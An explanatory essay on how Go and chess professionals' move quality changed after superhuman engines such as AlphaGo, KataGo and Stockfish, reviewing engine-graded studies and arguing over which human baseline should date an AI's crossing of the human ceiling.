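# How Go and chess players improved after superhuman AI, and which human baseline should date the crossing

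## Superhuman programs, human baselines and crossing dates

Computer programs overtook the best humans at chess in the decade or so after 1997 and at Go in 2016 and 2017. Superhuman AI here means programs stronger than the best unaided person on even terms. Professionals in both games then began studying with the programs, and their play changed. Shin et al. (2023) found that Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman AI arrived. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) found that professionals since 2016 leave more of the board unsettled at once than earlier professionals did.

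The human ceiling is the strength of the best unaided player, and the crossing date is when the best program first exceeds it. If players raise the ceiling by learning from programs, the crossing date depends on when we measure the ceiling, which makes that date harder to establish.

### How the games work, and how an engine scores a move

A chess player wins by checkmate, which means attacking the enemy king so that no legal move saves it. Games between strong players often end in draws.

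In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures an enemy stone, or a connected group of them, by filling the last empty intersection next to it. At the end, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and the higher total wins. The second player gets compensation called komi, typically 7.5 points. A weaker player can also start with handicap stones already on the board.

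An engine is a program that plays such a game and can score any position or move in it. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how KataGo, a Go engine, does this. A neural network takes in the position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a forecast of who will win. A search then refines these estimates. The program repeatedly follows a line of play from the current position, and at each step it picks the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average forecast from the lines already tried through that move. The other is a bonus that is larger for moves the network favours and shrinks as the search visits them more often. Each pass adds one new position to the search tree. The search spends more visits on moves whose forecasts stay good, and the averages settle into a number that Go players read as a win probability.

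A human move can be graded by subtracting the player's chance of winning after it from the chance after the engine's top-ranked move. If those chances are 53% and 56%, the move loses 3 percentage points. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, call this difference the Human-AI Gap. Chess engines have traditionally scored positions in pawns instead, so a move that worsens the evaluation by half a pawn loses 50 centipawns.

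The yardstick has known flaws. As Shin and colleagues point out, the "optimal" move is only the best one the engine can find, which may not be the best possible. KataGo also learned its win percentages from games against itself, so a position that is 95% won for the engine may be much less safe for a human. Engines have blind spots too. *Updates and a New Run*, a post about KataGo from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu developed it, describes two in the Go programs of the time: large fights that stretch across the board, and certain rare shapes. Humans could sometimes outplay the programs in these positions, even though the programs were superhuman on average over ordinary games.

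Elo ratings measure strength only from game results. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the expected score, with a win counting one and a draw one half. In the conversion table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, a 200-point gap gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.76 per game. If every rated player improved by the same amount, their expected scores against each other would not change, and neither would their ratings. A list of human Elo ratings therefore cannot show whether today's players are better than those of thirty years ago. That comparison needs a standard outside the pool of players, and an engine is the obvious choice.

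### From Deep Blue to KataGo

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, under tournament conditions in 1997. This is the best-known date for the crossing, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) cautions that winning one match does not prove a higher rating. Engines on ordinary PCs passed the top players in the following decade. By the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings, an engine named Rybka had done so by 2006.

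Go programs were far below this level. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) says that in 1997 the best of them, Handtalk, won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional on even terms. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, beat the 18-time world champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul.

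In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) recalls how the company built AlphaGo. The program learned first from human experts' games and then from hundreds of thousands of games against itself. Its 37th move in the second game against Lee looked like a mistake to the professional commentators, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to help AlphaGo.

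In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world. That October DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which had started from random play and used no human games. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). A more general successor, AlphaZero, learned chess through self-play within hours and beat Stockfish, then one of the best specialised chess engines.

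### Watching a program and owning one

DeepMind never released any of these programs to the public, which matters about as much as their victories for the question of what humans learned. After the Seoul match, Go professionals could replay AlphaGo's games, but the records showed only the moves played, not the moves AlphaGo had rejected or the replies it had predicted. Shin and colleagues describe players meeting to work out the reason for a move, with no way of checking their guesses.

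DeepMind partly answered them in December 2017 with an online tool, AlphaGo Teach. SiliconANGLE's *Learn Go tips from Google DeepMind's champion AI, AlphaGo* (2017) reported that it covered the 6,000 most popular opening sequences, drawn from 231,000 human games and from 75 that AlphaGo had played against people. Users could click through an opening and compare AlphaGo's win probabilities with the moves humans usually chose. The tool was more like an opening book than a practice opponent, because users had nothing to look up once a game left the stored sequences.

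In February 2017 the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released a free neural-network version of the Go engine Leela, which came close to professional strength on a personal computer. On 25 October 2017, within a week of DeepMind's publication of the AlphaGo Zero method, he released Leela Zero, an open-source copy of that method. Players could set up any position in Leela Zero and see candidate moves, a win probability for each, and the continuation the program expected.

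Shin and colleagues use that October day as the moment when players could first see the reasoning of superhuman AI. The date is probably some months early, because Pascutto released only code in October. The first network followed in November but was tiny, and volunteers then had to lend their computers to generate the games that trained it. By April 2018 Leela Zero was strong enough to finish third in a world tournament for Go programs.

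In 2018 Facebook released ELF OpenGo, a reimplementation of AlphaZero. Facebook AI (2019) described DeepMind's original programs as more of "an aspirational example" than a tool for other researchers. Training ELF took about two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors. KataGo, which appeared in February 2019, surpassed it after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 processors, and Wu released the code and trained networks publicly.

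KataGo also forecasts the final score and who will own each point of the board, which makes it a better teacher than a win probability alone would. Forecasting the score makes handicap games possible too. A program that estimates only its chance of winning rates almost every move as losing when it starts far behind, and, according to Jane Street, it then plays extremely badly. KataGo still distinguishes a 30-point loss from a 20-point loss, so it keeps finding good moves. South Korea's national team trains with it.

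Shin and colleagues think players improved because they could now see the program's reasoning. Henrik Karlsson, an essayist, is not sure. Players with a program at home can also ask it as many questions and play it as many times as they like, and it's hard to separate the effect of that quantity from the effect of seeing the reasoning.

Chess had no such clear break between watching programs play and owning them. Masters were already working with PC engines in the 1990s, when those engines were still weaker than the masters. This makes it hard to estimate how strong the masters would have become without them.

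### Why forecasters time the crossing

In October 2020 AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence for forecasting AI, published estimates of how long programs took to cross the human range, from beginner to best player. It estimated about 49 years for chess and more than 30 for Go. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* also lists English draughts, the video game StarCraft, and the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease.

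The dispute behind the project is about how wide the human range is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had argued that the difference between an ordinary person and Einstein is trivial compared with the difference between a mouse and a chimpanzee. If so, a machine that has taken decades to reach the ordinary person's level might pass Einstein almost at once; in a scenario on Slate Star Codex, the two events fall on 1 and 2 January of the same year. Katja Grace, the lead author of the AI Impacts estimates, had already used chess and Go as evidence against this view in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015). She observed that chess programs spent about four decades beating gradually better players, and that Go programs were moving up the ranks in much the same way.

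The speed of the crossing matters to forecasters because it affects how much warning people get. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a discussion post on a forum for effective altruists, describes this warning time as the interval between AI that is useful enough to affect the economy and AI that is capable enough to be dangerous. A slow crossing would give people years of experience with mediocre AI before AI became that capable.

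Board games may be limited evidence on this question. Grace suggested that chess programs may be a poor guide because they gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, whereas a very rough calculation gave human brains about 300 points per doubling in size. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* warns that the width of the human range alone supports almost no conclusion about the pace of AI. Harmful mutations enter the population in every generation, so people would differ a good deal in ability however easy or hard it was to improve on a brain.

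Anyone who still wants the number needs an end point, which is the human ceiling. The AI Impacts chess page uses the highest Elo rating any human has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and adds that this record is "likely higher than it would have been without chess AI existing". As support it cites Carlsen's admiration for AlphaZero, which is a weak example because he set the record in May 2014, more than three years before AlphaZero appeared. The suspicion is still reasonable, since ordinary engines had been superhuman for years by 2014.

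### Three baselines

There are at least three ways to define the human ceiling. A fixed baseline is the highest strength humans had reached before superhuman AI, held constant afterward. A contemporaneous baseline is the strength of the best human alive at the time of comparison. A post-AI baseline is the highest strength humans reach after learning from superhuman AI, and it applies to earlier programs too.

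Different human baselines can give different crossing dates. Suppose a game has an absolute scale of strength, unlike Elo, and people learn nothing from programs until one plays better than they do.

| Year | Best program | Best human alive |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 90 | 100 |
| 2011 | 102 | 100 |
| 2012 | 108 | 103 |
| 2013 | 114 | 107 |
| 2014 | 120 | 110 |

The humans did not improve after 2014. The crossing date is 2011 on the fixed baseline of 100. It is also 2011 on the contemporaneous baseline, because the best human alive that year was still at 100. On the post-AI baseline of 110, the crossing date is 2013, when a program first exceeded that level. By this standard, the programs of 2011 and 2012 were not superhuman, although each was stronger than every person alive at the time.

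If the players learn something from the weaker program of 2010, as chess masters did from weaker chess programs, they reach 103 a year earlier. The fixed baseline still gives 2011, but the contemporaneous baseline now gives a later date, 2012.

The choice of baseline is more than a convention because the programs being measured can change the human baseline. The humans in the table reached 110 only because they learned from a program at 102. If players had never had access to that program, the human ceiling might have stayed at 100, and all three baselines would have agreed. A post-AI baseline also can't be known at the time of the crossing. Nobody in 2011 could have known that it would be 110, and the crossing date stays provisional as long as people keep learning.

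In practice, people who announce a superhuman program use the contemporaneous baseline, since only players alive at the time are available to play it. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes an agent for an online strategy game. The agent led all ten weekly standings that overlapped its deployment, and it won 189 games and lost 67 against the player whom the community regards as the best of all time. The standings cannot show how that player would do against the same agent after studying it for a few years.

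## Professional Go moves graded by an engine, 1950 to 2021

Go professionals record their games move by move, so a modern engine can grade moves from 1955 and 2020 against the same standard. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used the engine KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The games came from Games of Go on Disk, a commercial archive. KataGo analyzed 10,000 game patterns for each move, or 58 billion in total. The study graded only the first 60 moves of each game, 30 by each player, so the 5.8 million moves come from just under 100,000 games.

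### From a single move to a yearly figure

The researchers' grade, the Decision Quality Index (DQI), is 100 minus the percentage points of win probability that a move gives up. If KataGo's top choice would leave Black with a 54% chance of winning and Black's actual move leaves 51.5%, the move scores 97.5. A player in a bad position can still score 100, because the index compares each move only with the best one available.

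The team took the median DQI of each player's moves in each year and modeled it as the sum of a constant for the player and a constant for the year (fixed effects). The player constants account for differences in skill between professionals, so the year constants reflect change within careers, such as whether the same people played better in 2019 than in 2014. The constant for 1950 is set to zero.

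The year constants barely changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. Knotwilg's *AI makes humans better*, a forum post that translates a press report on the study, gives figures between −0.2 and 0.2 up to 2015 and about 0.7 for 2018 to 2021. Shin and colleagues had expected more improvement before AI. One exception is that the quality of the first ten moves rose slightly and then fell during the 1980s. Shin and colleagues speculate that professionals may have found better openings in those years but dropped them because they couldn't tell how good they were.

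The flat stretch of the curve shows that individual professionals hardly improved their early moves over their careers. The professionals of 2015 could still have been better than those of 1950. If every generation had entered the profession stronger than the last, and each player had then stayed at the same level, the player constants would have absorbed all of that progress and the year constants would have stayed flat. For the same reason, the later jump cannot come from strong newcomers replacing weak veterans, which makes it more convincing. The timing alone can't prove that engines caused the jump, and a comparison with players who were away on military service is better evidence on whether they did.

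Gao, Zhang and Li (2022), in *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)*, found a similar drop in errors in a different archive, which holds 98,525 games by 2,007 professionals over the same years. They had KataGo run a light search of 100 simulations per move, and 1,000 where the evaluation had jumped. After AlphaGo appeared, the average loss per move fell in both win probability and points on the board. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on one archive or one unit of measurement, though both studies rely on KataGo.

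### The regression, and what 0.6 points is worth

Shin and colleagues also ran a regression on individual moves. It predicts a move's DQI from whether the player made it before or after superhuman AI arrived and whether it was "novel", meaning the first move in its game to create a sequence not found in the archive. The regression also includes constants to adjust for the player and the move number, since move 5 is usually easier than move 45.

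The coefficient for "after AI" is +0.598, the one for a novel move is −0.608, and the interaction, which is the extra gain that novel moves made after AI, is +0.515. All three are in percentage points of win probability. Taking an ordinary move before AI as zero, they combine like this:

| | Before AI | After AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move | 0 | +0.598 | 0.598 |
| Novel move | −0.608 | +0.505 | 1.113 |

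Ordinary moves thus improved by about 0.6 points and novel moves by about 1.1. The standard errors are around 0.02 or less, so chance is unlikely to explain these gains. Novel moves were on average 0.6 points worse than ordinary ones before AI, but only about 0.1 points worse afterwards.

A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to 18 points by move 60. If a professional from after 2016 played an otherwise equal one from before, starting from a level position, the later player's chance of winning at move 60 would be about 68% instead of 50%.

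That sum is rough because it assumes a player makes the average gain on every move, and because win probabilities can't simply be added. A player already at 95% can gain only five more points. The 68% is also KataGo's estimate, and a human with the same lead would win less often.

A gain of 18 percentage points is equivalent to a lead of slightly more than one point on the board at the start of a game. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, an essay by a competitive Go player, reports that an engine on a home computer gives White a 60% chance of winning from an empty board with a komi of 7.5 and a 44% chance with a komi of 6.5. One point of score is therefore worth about 16 percentage points at that stage.

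In an earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) used Leela Zero to grade 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. Up to move 150, the eventual winners gave up an average of 3.43 percentage points a move and the losers 3.88. Over 75 moves each, that adds up to a gap of about 34 points. The 18 points gained in the opening would be roughly half of that gap, though the two studies used different engines.

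The true gain may be larger. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that Choi and colleagues found the quality of professional moves rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and that the gain levelled off at two points in less than two years. A before-and-after average like 0.598 may be lower partly because it includes the months when players were only beginning to learn. Because the estimates differ by a factor of three, the 18-point sum is at best an indication of size.

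### How much of the gain came from novelty

The title of the 2023 paper attributes the improvement to novelty. Shin and colleagues measure novelty by finding the novel move in each game and subtracting its number from 60. If the archive already contains a game's first nine moves in that order but not its first ten, move 10 is the novel move and the game's Novelty Index is 50. A higher index means the players departed from known sequences earlier.

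This index should fall over time, because every new game adds sequences that later games can repeat. It drifted down over the decades, then jumped after superhuman AI arrived. A second measure of novelty, in the paper's appendix, also rose. But the increase may not have lasted. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) looked at the first two moves of games in the same archive and found a spike of change in 2018 that soon faded.

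Novel moves improved by 0.515 points more than ordinary ones, but each game has only one novel move among its 60 graded moves, so the extra improvement adds less than 0.01 points to the average per move. Ordinary moves account for nearly all of the measured improvement.

Novelty could still have helped indirectly. In the thread that Knotwilg started, a player called jeromie suggests that engines encourage experiments because they can evaluate the idea itself. Before engines, a player who tried a new move and lost often couldn't tell whether the mistake was the move or the follow-up. On this account, players experiment more in practice and choose better moves in tournaments, including when they choose an old one. Shin and colleagues are more cautious than their title and leave open whether novelty caused the better decisions.

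### The memorisation tests

Perhaps players simply learned the engines' moves by heart. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways.

The team removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's top choice and repeated the analysis on the rest. The remaining moves showed a similar improvement after 2016, which would not be expected if players had only been copying top choices.

The researchers then split the 60 moves into six blocks of ten. By move 21, 99% of games no longer match any sequence in the archive, so the players face a position new to professional Go and can't have memorised the best move. Quality still rose in the blocks from move 21 to move 50. Shin and colleagues do not list moves 51 to 60 among the blocks that improved.

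Players' replies to unexpected moves improved too. Suppose the first two moves of a game match KataGo's choices and the third, by Black, does not. A White player who has memorised KataGo's sequence must now choose a reply without its help.

Two more tests concerned novelty. In the first, the Novelty Index rose even when the team counted only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice. The second addressed the possibility that players might have been repeating ideas an engine had shown them in private, which would look novel in an archive of human games. The team generated 600,000 moves of engine-against-engine play and inserted them into the archive as if they dated from just before superhuman AI, so that copying one of those sequences would no longer count as novel. The trend hardly changed. This test is weaker than its size implies, because 600,000 moves make only 10,000 games at 60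 moves a game, and players who study at home can ask an engine about positions from their own games, which it may never reach when it plays itself.

*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, an essay by a Go player, finds none of the tests convincing. It argues that Shin and colleagues misunderstand how Go players memorise. In chess, the whole position matters to the next move and players memorise whole positions, whereas Go players memorise *joseki*, standard sequences for one part of the board, usually a corner. Early in the game, these areas hardly affect one another. The essay shows a position at move 36 of a practice game. An online database had contained nothing like the full board since move 7, yet every move had been one that the player had memorised for that corner or side.

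The other tests have a related weakness. The essayist writes that engines usually rate more than ten early moves as almost equal, and that strong players know roughly which ones they are. A player who has memorised the engine's third choice therefore counts as not having copied the engine. An opponent who "deviates" may have played another move that both sides have studied. According to the essay, Shin and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that their notion of novelty is a bit too simple for Go.

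The essayist seems right. The tests make it unlikely that players memorised the engine's top moves for whole boards, but they do little to rule out local memorisation. Shin and colleagues conclude that memorisation "cannot be the sole explanation", but it could still be the main one.

Some evidence suggests that the change goes beyond the corners. Cerioli and colleagues take KataGo's forecast of who will own each point and measure how strongly the forecasts for different points vary together. In professional games since AI arrived, the regions of the board depend on each other more than before, as they do in games between engines. Replacing old corner sequences with new ones would not obviously produce that result, although some of the new sequences may leave more of the board unsettled.

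But the essay's conclusion that Go AI has had "a minimal impact on human performance" is too strong. A professional who reaches move 50 in a better position is harder to beat, even if every move came from memory. The human ceiling is defined by playing strength, so memorised moves count towards it. They would help less against an opponent who steers the game away from familiar patterns.

### An engine grading its own pupils

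Professionals have been studying with KataGo itself and with Leela Zero, which learned in much the same way. The engine grading their moves is therefore similar to the one they studied with, and sometimes the same program. If these engines slightly overrate a corner move that is no better than the traditional one, players who adopt it will get higher grades without becoming harder to beat.

The objection is serious because the effect is small. If a point on the board is worth 16 percentage points, 0.6 percentage points is about four hundredths of a board point per move. An engine could plausibly be wrong by that much about a whole family of openings.

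Shin and colleagues reply that a superhuman engine provides an objective standard, and they have checked its grades against facts known independently. One check in the 2020 study involved a 13-year-old professional who later confessed to using an engine in an online tournament match. Over her first 50 moves in that match she gave up 1.02 percentage points a move, compared with 2.35 in her other 51 games. This confirms that the measure can detect engine moves but does not answer the objection, because someone copying an engine would get good grades from a similar engine even if both were wrong.

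The comparison of winners and losers is a little better, since the results come from games between humans. But the difference is partly arithmetic, because a player loses a level game by giving up more winning chances than the opponent does. The most useful check is Gao and colleagues' finding that higher-rated players lose less per move when KataGo evaluates their games. Ratings depend on results across many games, not on KataGo's evaluations. But they compare people who were playing at around the same time, so the grades could be reliable for ranking the players of 2015 and still exaggerate how much those players had improved by 2019.

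Historical games give some evidence that the engine's judgments are sound. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) describes a replay of 300 years of human games through a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Humans and the program agreed on more and more moves over the centuries, and agreement climbed steeply from 2017. For most of that time players could not have been copying a program, so they and the self-taught program were arriving at the same moves independently. This suggests that the moves are good and not just a quirk of the program. The steep rise from 2017 isn't evidence either way, because agreement would increase whether players had learned better moves or merely adopted the program's habits.

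Results against an opponent of fixed strength would be stronger evidence, because the final score doesn't require an engine's opinion of each move.

### Changes in komi

Standard komi, the points White receives as compensation, rose during the period from 4.5 to 5.5 and eventually to 6.5, according to Beheim. An engine with the wrong komi misjudges who is ahead, and the error matters most near the end, when a point or less can decide the game. KataGo can adjust to different komi, as Gao and colleagues point out, but Leela Zero cannot. Shin and colleagues left every move after the 150th out of their comparison of winners and losers because Leela Zero applied the Chinese compensation rule to games played under other rules.

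Decades are hard to compare even with the correct komi, because a mistake changes win probability most when the game is close. By the essay's estimate, a one-point mistake early in a level game often lowers a player's win probability by 10 to 20 percentage points, while a player who is down to a 10% chance can't lose more than 10 percentage points. With a komi of 4.5, Black starts well ahead by a modern engine's estimate, so a mistake of the same size on the board lowers win probability less than it would under today's komi. The professionals of the 1950s may therefore look better than they were, and the curve could fail to show a real improvement between then and the end of the century.

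Komi can't explain the jump after 2016, because it had reached its modern values years earlier. It should also have only a limited effect on the regression, because most games in the "before AI" period are recent. More than 70% of the games between 1946 and 2015 date from 1992 or later, by Beheim's counts from a 2024 edition of the archive.

### The later part of the game

The Korean professional games in the 2020 study averaged 216 moves, so the first 60 are little more than a quarter of a game. Shin and colleagues analyzed those moves in the 2023 paper because their earlier work had found that learning was concentrated there. That's reasonable for studying how players learn, but the gain over those moves overstates how much players improved overall. If nothing changed after move 60, the average gain across a whole game would be about 0.17 percentage points a move instead of 0.6.

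In the 2020 study, the average error starts small, grows as the groups of stones begin to fight, and shrinks again when few sensible moves remain. After AI, errors became smaller in the first 50 moves, but the error curves from before and after AI overlap between moves 51 and 140. The essayist concludes that players have stagnated in the part of the game that matters, because the first 60 moves are "almost never decisive" and a typical tournament game requires only five to ten real decisions in that stretch.

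Shin and colleagues offer the milder explanation that middle-game positions may be so complex, and vary so much between games, that players struggle to extract principles from them. The data may also have ended too early to tell. They stop in March 2020, less than two and a half years after the release of Leela Zero's code, and players would probably learn new openings faster than new ways of fighting.

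The data from Gao and colleagues do not settle whether players improved beyond the opening. Players' average losses fell after AlphaGo, but a whole-game average would fall even if only the opening had improved. Agreement with KataGo's preferred moves rose significantly in the first 50 moves and much more slowly in later moves. The slower rise may mean that players have learned something about the middle game, or that engine openings lead to positions where the best move is easier to find.

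### Average professionals and the best player

The yearly curve averages each player's median for the year and gives the world champion the same weight as any other professional, so it describes professionals in general. The average would rise if weaker professionals improved and the champion did not, even though the best human level of play would be unchanged.

Shin and colleagues raised this possibility in 2020 but thought the opposite was also possible. Top players used to have an advantage because they could discuss new ideas with one another, and now everyone can consult an engine stronger than any of them. But stronger players may be better at understanding why a strange engine move works. Bilalić and colleagues also report a finding by Choi and colleagues that younger players improved considerably more than older ones. This may mean that the highest level of play rose, since players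 in their twenties have dominated professional competition this century and some of the best probably improved.

Because each player has a separate constant, someone who turned professional in 2019, and so has no earlier games, contributes nothing to the comparison between the years before AI and the years after. But players who grew up with engines may be the ones who raise the top level of play most. Shin and colleagues have posted their code and KataGo's output on the Open Science Framework, a public repository. With a list of historical ratings, another team could use them to draw a separate curve for the ten best players of each year without rerunning the engine.

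## Elite chess moves graded by an engine

For *Computers and chess masters*, published in the *British Journal of Psychology*, Merim Bilalić, Mario Graf and Nemanja Vaci graded 11.6 million moves by elite players and their opponents. The elite players were the 20 highest-rated players, 20 highest-rated juniors (under 20) and 20 highest-rated seniors (over 65) of each year from 1985 to 2021. The researchers had predicted that engines would help the top players and the juniors more than the seniors. They found mostly gradual improvement, with one sharp gain among the juniors around 1999, and no sign yet that the neural-network engines of the late 2010s had made the best players better.

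### From centipawns to accuracy

The team used only games played at normal tournament speed. It graded moves 11 to 60 with Stockfish 16, an engine rated about 700 points above Magnus Carlsen. It left out the first ten moves because they are well-known theory at this level, and moves after the 60th because few pieces remain by then.

The simplest grade is average centipawn loss, which is how much each move lowers the engine's evaluation of the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, averaged over a game. A player who loses 40 centipawns on one move of a 30-move game, 20 on another and none on the rest has an average of 2.

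The same centipawn loss can matter much more in one position than in another. Cmiel (2025), in *Discussion about the level of play at the World Championship match*, contrasts a fall in the evaluation from +9 to +7 with a fall from +2 to 0. Both are losses of 200 centipawns, but the first player is still winning easily and the second has given up the win. Bilalić and colleagues therefore relied mainly on accuracy, a percentage that the free chess website Lichess also shows its users. The calculation converts each evaluation into a chance of winning and grades a move by how far it lowers that chance, much as the DQI does for Go. By Lichess's formula, the fall from +9 to +7 lowers the chance of winning by about 4 percentage points, and the fall from +2 to 0 lowers it by about 18. The penalty grows fastest for small errors. *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy* explains that losing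 the first 0.1 of expected score lowers a move's grade more than losing another 0.1 after the move has already lost 0.3.

The team also counted "optimal moves", which match Stockfish's first choice, and sorted errors by size, from inaccuracies (50 to 100 centipawns) to blunders (200 or more).

### The search for sudden jumps

The team fitted change-point models to find out whether players improved gradually or suddenly. Unlike an ordinary regression, which fits one line to all the yearly figures, a change-point model lets quality jump from one level to another, and it estimates both levels and the year of the jump. The team used a Bayesian version, which gives a probability for each possible year.

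Adding a break nearly always brings the line closer to the data, even if nothing changed, so the team tested each model by leaving out one data point at a time, fitting the model to the rest and checking how well it predicted the missing point. Of 11 models, the one that predicted best had a flat stretch, a single jump and then a sloping line, with dates and slopes that could differ between the three groups. It outperformed the second-best model by more than four standard errors. It also predicted best when the team fitted the models to the players' games with White and tested them on the same players' games with Black.

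| Group | Jump in accuracy | Jump in optimal moves | Correlation of accuracy with engine strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | None | About 1986 | 0.75 |
| Juniors | About 1999 | About 1999 | 0.57 |
| Seniors | Mid-2010s | Mid-2010s | 0.52 |

The 1986 jump for the top 20 falls in the second year of the data, so the model has in effect fitted one sloping line to the whole period, and the jump is not real. The seniors' jump is also doubtful, because few of them played in the early years, and Bilalić and colleagues suspect that it only reflects better data.

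The juniors' jump is the most convincing, since nearly all the estimates place it between 1998 and 2000, but it may be smaller than it looks. As the paper lists them, none of the 11 models allows for quality rising both before and after a jump. A separate smoothed curve shows that juniors were already improving before the late 1990s, so a model that uses a single average for those years will start the jump from too low a point.

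The smoothed curve for the top 20 is flat until the mid-to-late 1990s, rises for about fifteen years until the early 2010s, levels off and then dips. "Steady improvement over four decades" is therefore a loose description of this group too.

The last column correlates each group's yearly accuracy with the rating of the best engine then available to the public. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that rise over the same decades will correlate. The number of people with an internet connection, for example, would probably correlate with accuracy about as strongly as engine strength does.

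### Whether neural-network engines helped

The same team's earlier conference abstract, *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, reported a different result. It drew on 2.8 million decisions and described two substantial improvements, one in the late 1990s with personal computers and the internet, and one in the late 2010s with neural-network engines. It claimed that adult elite players had gained a good deal from the new engines.

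In the full paper, which has four times as many decisions, the second improvement no longer appears and the first is still a jump only for the juniors. Vaci, in *AI & Chess decisions*, summarises the new result as a "general absence of sudden changes". The full paper's background section still states that the best players "markedly improved their performance at two points in history", which contradicts its results. Bilalić and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The larger sample is the most likely reason, and the later result deserves more weight.

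Even so, the data, which end in 2021, could hardly have shown an effect of neural-network engines. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method, appeared in 2018, and Stockfish added a neural network in 2020. The data cover only three full years after Leela's release, and the pandemic disrupted two of them.

Accuracy among the top players and juniors fell in both pandemic years. Bilalić and colleagues suggest shorter thinking times or playing tournaments from home as the cause. A working paper by Christian Seel and co-authors supports the second explanation. They found that the same players performed significantly worse online than over the board. The drop could have hidden any improvement from better engines.

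Carlsen is an obvious player to check, because he called AlphaZero his hero in 2019 and said it had made him a very different one. From 2018 he gave up material more often for long-term advantages. Between July 2018 and October 2020 he played 125 games without losing, a record in elite tournaments, and won 42 of them. Yet his accuracy in 2018 and 2019 was slightly below his peak in 2012 and 2013.

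A player can become harder to beat without becoming more accurate. Mehmet Ismail, an economist at King's College London whose work Cmiel describes, has built a score that rewards good results as well as accurate moves. Carlsen has the highest score of any world champion in championship matches, although Viswanathan Anand was more accurate. Ismail attributes this to Carlsen sometimes departing from the engine's first choice in ways that provoke opponents' mistakes. If Carlsen learned to do more of this from AlphaZero, an accuracy curve would not show it.

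### World champions and their opponents since 1890

The longest record is in *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020), which compares moves from more than 24,000 games with those chosen by an older engine, Stockfish 8. *Better than our predecessors* (2020), an account from Sunde's university, LMU, adds that the 1.6 million moves were played between 1890 and 2014 by world champions and their opponents. The researchers left out the heavily studied moves at the beginning and end of games.

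The quality of play rose steadily through the twentieth century. Nautilus' *Scientists Analyzed 24,000 Chess Matches to Understand Cognition* quotes the researchers' finding of "a steepening of the performance increase during the 1990s". Most of the century's rise cannot be due to engines, since commercial chess computers went on sale only in 1977 and were of little use to masters for years after that. Nobody knows how long the earlier trend would have continued without engines.

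The two chess studies also disagree about the size of the later gain. Bilalić and colleagues report that between the mid-1990s and 2010 the share of optimal moves rose by more than 8% in the champions' data but by only about 2% among the top 20. They point to the champions study's narrower focus. That study's figures also include the champions' opponents, so stronger opposition in later years could have raised the average without any individual improving. The smaller figure seems safer for estimating the human ceiling.

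Strittmatter and colleagues find that performance rises with age and plateaus at around 35, but that this whole profile shifted toward younger ages over the century. They associate the shift with cohort effects, in which people born later play better at a given age than their predecessors did. A period effect would instead improve the play of all age groups in the same years. They suggest that later generations had more experience, possibly because of digital training.

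Researchers can't separate these effects without making assumptions, because a player's birth year and age always add up to the calendar year. But if the finding is right, much of the progress in chess came from new players who had learned the game under better conditions. The juniors' gain around 1999 fits that pattern. Go professionals, by contrast, got better in the middle of their careers once AI arrived, which is a period effect.

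### World championship games

Lichess has graded every world championship game from 1886 to 2021 with Stockfish 14. The results, which cynosureChess, in *Exact, Exacting*, presents, run from wild inaccuracy to near perfection:

- In some nineteenth-century games, the two players' average centipawn losses add up to more than 200. Many modern club players do better in bullet chess, where each side has only a minute or two for the whole game.
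- Emanuel Lasker and José Raúl Capablanca, champions in the early twentieth century, brought the losses down to levels comparable with those of later champions before computers.
- From about 2007 the losses fell again and varied less from game to game.
- In the third game of the 2021 match, Carlsen averaged a loss of 2 centipawns and Ian Nepomniachtchi 3, the lowest combined figure up to that point.

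The old records contain mistakes that make past players look worse than they were, but a few such errors would not create the overall trend. For example, a reader noted on the *Exact, Exacting* discussion page that one 1957 game in the data had Mikhail Botvinnik overlook a whole rook, which he never did.

A more serious problem is that some games are much easier to play accurately than others. The most accurate games in the Lichess data were mostly short. The players often followed deeply analysed openings, or openings in which several moves were about equally good, then exchanged pieces quickly and reached endings where any sensible move led to a draw. Carlsen and Nepomniachtchi's third game was also a draw.

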